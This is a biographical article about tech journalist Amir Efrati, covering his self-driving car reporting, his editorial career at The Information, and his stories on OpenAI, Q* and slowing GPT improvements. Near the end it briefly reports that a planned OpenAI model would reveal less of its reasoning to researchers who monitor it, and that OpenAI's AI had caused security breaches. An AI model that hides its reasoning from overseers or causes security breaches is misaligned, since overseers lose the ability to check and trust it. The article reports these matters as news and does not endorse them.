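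In March 2018 Efrati reported the opposite problem at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. He wrote that its cars "frequently swerve and hesitate" and sometimes slowed or stopped for a bush at the side of the street. Ars Technica pointed out that this could mean either poor software or sensible caution, since a car that brakes too often is safer than one that misses a pedestrian. Even if the cause was caution, a car that stops for bushes is not ready to carry paying passengers.

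Cruise did start a driverless taxi service in San Francisco, but California suspended its permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo's prospects looked better even in 2018. *Who's Winning the Self-Driving Car Race?* (2018), a Bloomberg article published in Fortune three weeks after Efrati's Tempe story, placed Waymo ahead of all its competitors. That August, Efrati reported that Waymo's vans had difficulty with some left turns and annoyed people who lived and worked near its base in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo said that its cars were continually learning and that safety was its priority. In 2020, he reported in The Information that investors had valued Waymo at $30 billion, less than it had sought.

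His doubts were reasonable at the time, but Waymo has since overcome many of the limits he described. It opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, and by 2026 it was selling them in several large American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles. The Information has more recently run a headline about a potential $100 billion valuation for Waymo, more than three times the 2020 figure. Uber gave up developing its own self-driving cars in 2020 and now offers Waymo rides through its app in some cities.

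Efrati's profile also mentions his reporting on the dangers and limits of Tesla's self-driving work, without naming an article. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, years later than its chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted. At first, an employee rode in each car.

### The SABEW awards

According to The Information's profile of Efrati, he won an award every year from 2017 to 2020 from the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), an American association of business journalists, for his reporting on Uber's "corporate missteps" and on self-driving development at Tesla, Uber, Waymo and Cruise. The profile does not say which articles won in which year or whether he shared any of the prizes.

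SABEW's announcement of the 2018 award, *Travel/Transportation; Small* (2019), names the winning entry as "The limits and dangers of self-driving cars" and lists Efrati as its only contributor. The judges called his work "enterprising, enlightening and, most importantly, a little frightening", and praised the depth of his sources inside the companies. They also quoted his warning that expectations for fully self-driving cars "should be curbed significantly". Efrati has since judged the competition himself, according to SABEW's *Thanks to our 2025 Best in Business Judges!* (2026).

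## Executive editor and reporter on AI labs

Efrati became a newsroom manager around the time his run of prizes for self-driving coverage ended, probably in late 2020 or early 2021. In November 2020 The Information's about page, which opened with Lessin's *Letter From the Editor*, still had a testimonial from him as a "senior reporter", but this is weak evidence because companies seldom update their testimonials. By 26 March 2021 he was signing a staff memo as executive editor, which Roush (2021) printed in *The Information hires Krouse to cover Google parent*. Cynopsis' *The Impact of Tech*, an undated interview, introduces him as "newly-named" and quotes him on the recession "we're in at the moment", which fits the same months.

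Efrati later shared the executive editor job with Martin Peers, a former media editor at the Journal. Peers joined The Information in 2014 and became managing editor in December 2015, at the end of a year in which the full-time staff grew from seven to 15, according to *The Information names Peers its ME* (Roush, 2015). His profile at The Information lists him as managing editor through 2021, so he probably rose to Efrati's rank around the start of 2022. Efrati was still "executive editor" in a July 2022 staff note that he signed with Lessin, which appears in *Mandaro named ME at The Information* (Roush, 2022). By October 2024 his title was "co-executive editor". Lessin still called both men "executive editors" in March 2026, so the "co-" may not have changed Efrati's work much.

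On 15 October 2026, Nick Wingfield, the features editor and a former New York Times reporter, replaced Peers as co-executive editor alongside Efrati. Peers became editor-at-large and will work on expanding the site's newsletters, according to *The Information Promotes Nick Wingfield to Co-Executive Editor* (Katz, 2026).

### Running a newsroom and still reporting

Efrati's memos show him hiring reporters and assigning their beats. In March 2021, he assigned Sarah Krouse, who came from the Journal, to cover Alphabet, which he had once covered himself. He told the staff that the company's internal culture was "a never-ending fount of drama".

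His most important hire for the AI beat was probably Stephanie Palazzolo, who came from Insider in mid-2023 to run a newsletter on artificial intelligence. She had covered AI startups after two years as a technology banker at Morgan Stanley. In a memo published by Talking Biz News, Efrati said he wanted the newsletter to explain how AI was "boosting some companies and maiming others". He also praised her reporting on "round-tripping", in which cloud companies fund their own customers. For example, if a cloud company invests $100 million in a startup and the startup spends $80 million of it on the company's computing services, the cloud company records $80 million in sales funded by its own investment.

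In October 2024, Efrati announced three more hires in a memo (Roush, 2024, *The Information hires three new reporters*). Catherine Perloff would cover media, advertising and AI, and Sri Muppidi would cover venture capital and startups. Kevin McLaughlin was returning after more than a year away, during which he had kept texting tips to his former colleagues. Efrati credited McLaughlin with helping to lead the site's early coverage of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, and mentioned an internal "AI Huddle" where reporters discussed the subject. He also wrote that McLaughlin's reporting had "forced" the chief executive of DataRobot, an AI software company, to resign. Lessin had used the same verb about Efrati's law school article when she hired him, but hiring memos are weak evidence of cause and effect.

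Unlike most executive editors, Efrati does a lot of his own reporting. In a March 2026 memo to staff, which appears in Roush (2026), *The Information hires Dean as San Francisco bureau chief*, Lessin described Efrati and Peers as "among our most prolific reporters and writers". She had reason to flatter them, but Efrati's regular bylines support her claim. Other managers took on some of the work that might have kept him from reporting. Laura Mandaro, for example, became responsible for training and mentoring in 2022.

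By April 2026 The Information listed about three dozen people on its editorial staff, compared with about eight employees at its launch. In early 2025 Julia Black and Paris Martineau, who wrote features for the weekend section, lost their jobs. Martineau posted that the company had laid her off along with two-thirds of the features team, according to Cartwright and Somaiya's media newsletter, Breaker. Lessin replied publicly that there were "no layoffs" and that she would not discuss any individual reporter's performance.

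Cartwright returned to the subject on 20 October 2026 with "The Information Brain Drain". Breaker promoted it by saying that an email from Lessin to her staff had ignored "an elephant in the room". Anonymous current and former employees told Cartwright that Lessin pressed people to imitate "tech bro" culture, according to a summary by Talking Biz News.

Some of the departures affected the coverage that Efrati helps run. That autumn The New York Times hired Cory Weinberg, who had covered the AI lab Anthropic since June, and Grace Kay, who covered Elon Musk's companies. Jemima McEvoy moved from the weekend section to OpenAI. Reporters who leave can take their sources with them, as Efrati did when he left the Journal, which is a serious risk for a site that sells exclusives.

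### From cloud computing to OpenAI

Efrati reported on deep learning and DeepMind in 2013 and 2014, but AI labs became his main subject only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The stories listed on his page at The Information show the change, though the samples below are small and he shared some of the bylines.

| Period | Subjects |
|---|---|
| About March 2021 | A departing sales chief at Google Cloud; a new head for Amazon's cloud business; Instacart's plans to go public |
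| Spring 2023 | The merger of DeepMind with Google Brain; an AI chip team's move into Google's cloud unit; the Google chief executive's pay; Twitter under Musk |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI's decision to stay under its nonprofit; its research on AI that produces new ideas; a social feature for ChatGPT; Oracle's data center for OpenAI |

Reporting on AI labs overlapped with Efrati's existing coverage of cloud companies. The labs needed huge amounts of computing to train and run large AI models, and they bought most of it from those companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its main supplier of computing, and Google both sold cloud computing and owned DeepMind. A reporter with sources in cloud computing was therefore well placed to hear what the labs were doing.

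Much of his reporting on the labs covers their finances, managers and unreleased products. In mid-2025, for example, The Information ran his newsletter item on AI startups, whose combined annualized revenue had passed $15 billion. Annualized revenue is usually one recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so it can differ from what the startups earned over the past year. He and Palazzolo also wrote about how Fidji Simo, whom OpenAI had just hired from Instacart to run its applications business, would fill gaps in chief executive Sam Altman's management.

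Stories about plans are harder to judge than stories about decisions. In 2021, The Information reported that Instacart was aiming to go public in the fourth quarter. The report may well have been right about the company's intentions, but Instacart did not go public until September 2023. By contrast, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control, so readers could check the news at once. Efrati and two colleagues interpreted the announcement in a newsletter that The Information headlined "What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means".

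### Q* and the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 and gave only a vague reason, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Five days later, as the company was bringing him back, Efrati and Jon Victor published "OpenAI Made an AI Breakthrough Before Altman Firing, Stoking Excitement and Concern".

Citing only unnamed sources, they reported that work led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the board members who had removed Altman, had produced a technical advance. Two other researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, had used it to build a model called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve math problems it had not seen before. The problems were basic, but solving new ones mattered because a language model can sometimes answer a familiar problem by reproducing something close to its training data. A new problem better tests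 whether the model can work through the steps. They also reported that a demonstration had circulated inside the company and that the pace of progress had alarmed some safety researchers.

Reuters went further the same day, reporting that several researchers had written to the board before the firing about a discovery they feared could threaten humanity, though Reuters had not seen the letter. Reuters also reported that Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson then said that Murati had only told employees what the media would report, without commenting on its accuracy. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. Asked about Q* a week later, Altman told The Verge he had no comment on "that unfortunate leak", which does not seem to deny that the project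 existed.

The technical part of Efrati and Victor's story has held up well. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the Q* project "Strawberry", and in September the company released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for the earlier GPT-4o. The link between Q* and o1 rests mainly on unnamed sources, but o1 fits the story's description of Q*.

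There is much less support for the theory, which spread quickly online, that Altman was fired because of Q*. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the firing, found that it resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, but Helen Toner, who had voted to remove Altman, also later said the board did so because he had repeatedly withheld information from it. Efrati and Victor had not reported that Q* caused the firing, but a headline that put the breakthrough "before" it encouraged readers to connect the two.

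According to his profile, Efrati's OpenAI coverage was part of a package that won a SABEW award in 2023. A package combines several pieces, often by several reporters, so the prize is weaker evidence of his own work than the 2018 award, for which SABEW named only him.

### The report that GPT models were improving more slowly

On 9 November 2024, Efrati, Palazzolo and Erin Woo published "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows", about OpenAI's next large model, Orion. Employees who had tried Orion told them that it was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was far smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some researchers thought it was not reliably better at certain tasks, and one employee mentioned coding.

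OpenAI had built each GPT model largely by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. According to the article, one difficulty was that the company was running short of good new text. It had set up a team to find ways around the shortage, such as training on text from other AI models. It was also putting more effort into reasoning models like o1, which improve partly by using more computing power while they answer.

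Altman's best-known response, posted on X a few days later, was "there is no wall". He did not mention the article. But other reporting supported the article. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

Orion came out as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which made it possible to check the claims against OpenAI's own published tests:

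| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 31% | 38% | 61% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on both tests, so the doubts about coding were either somewhat too pessimistic or based on an unfinished version. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did far better than either. OpenAI had said GPT-4.5 was expensive to run, and withdrew it from its service for developers that July. The article was right that a bigger model trained in the old way would be a modest step forward, and right about where OpenAI would look for larger gains.

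The headline specified "GPT" improvements, but a general reader could easily have missed the distinction, and many wrongly took it to mean that AI progress in general was slowing. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures reflect everything the labs do to improve a model, including reasoning training and better tools, so they don't refute a claim about pretraining alone, but they do show that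 the claim was of little use for predicting the next two years of AI progress.

### Recent coverage and Efrati's own views

By 2026, much of The Information's AI coverage was about the labs' safety problems. In September it reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model improved performance but would make the model reveal less of its "thinking" (*OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*). That matters because researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something it should not do. The same month, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described OpenAI rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears among employees and others.

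In November, The Information published *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The startup was Goodfire, which studies why AI models behave as they do and whose investors include Anthropic. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. As co-executive editor, Efrati shares responsibility for such coverage whoever writes it, but the article is better evidence of the newsroom's priorities than of his own reporting.

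He has been most direct about his doubts when writing about money. In a post on The Information's forum titled "Nvidia is No. 1. Should It Be?", he asked subscribers what they thought of the chip maker becoming the world's most valuable company, which first happened in June 2024. He wrote that "AI computing is real" and that the technology giants' investments in data centers and power were too. But he wondered whether there was "a problematic gap" between the hundreds of billions of dollars invested and the revenue or savings AI was producing.

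Efrati later put AI startups' revenue at $15 billion, which would be 5% of, for example, $300 billion of investment. The comparison makes AI look worse than it was, because data centers last for years and the large technology companies have AI revenue of their own. But some of the startups' revenue may have come from customers who were spending investors' money, and round-tripping can inflate the cloud companies' sales too. Efrati posed the point as a question, so it would be unfair to count the post as a prediction that AI stocks would fall.

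He had asked much the same thing about Figma, a design software company that Adobe agreed to buy for $20 billion in 2022. Efrati called the price "incredible" and asked whether the deal was wise at 50 to 60 times Figma's annual recurring revenue, which implies sales of roughly $330 million to $400 million a year. Adobe and Figma abandoned the deal in December 2023 because regulators in Europe and Britain opposed it.

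In the Cynopsis interview, he said that technology reporters now had to be specialists because "if they aren't, they won't get far", and that it made sense for a publication to put several reporters on a single large company. The Information has since taken a similar approach to AI, assigning dedicated reporters to OpenAI and Anthropic. He also approved of journalists acting as watchdogs when companies such as Facebook failed to enforce their own rules.

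None of these remarks is about AI safety or how governments should regulate AI. His choice of stories doesn't show his opinion on either, since alarm among OpenAI's researchers was news whether or not he thought it was justified.
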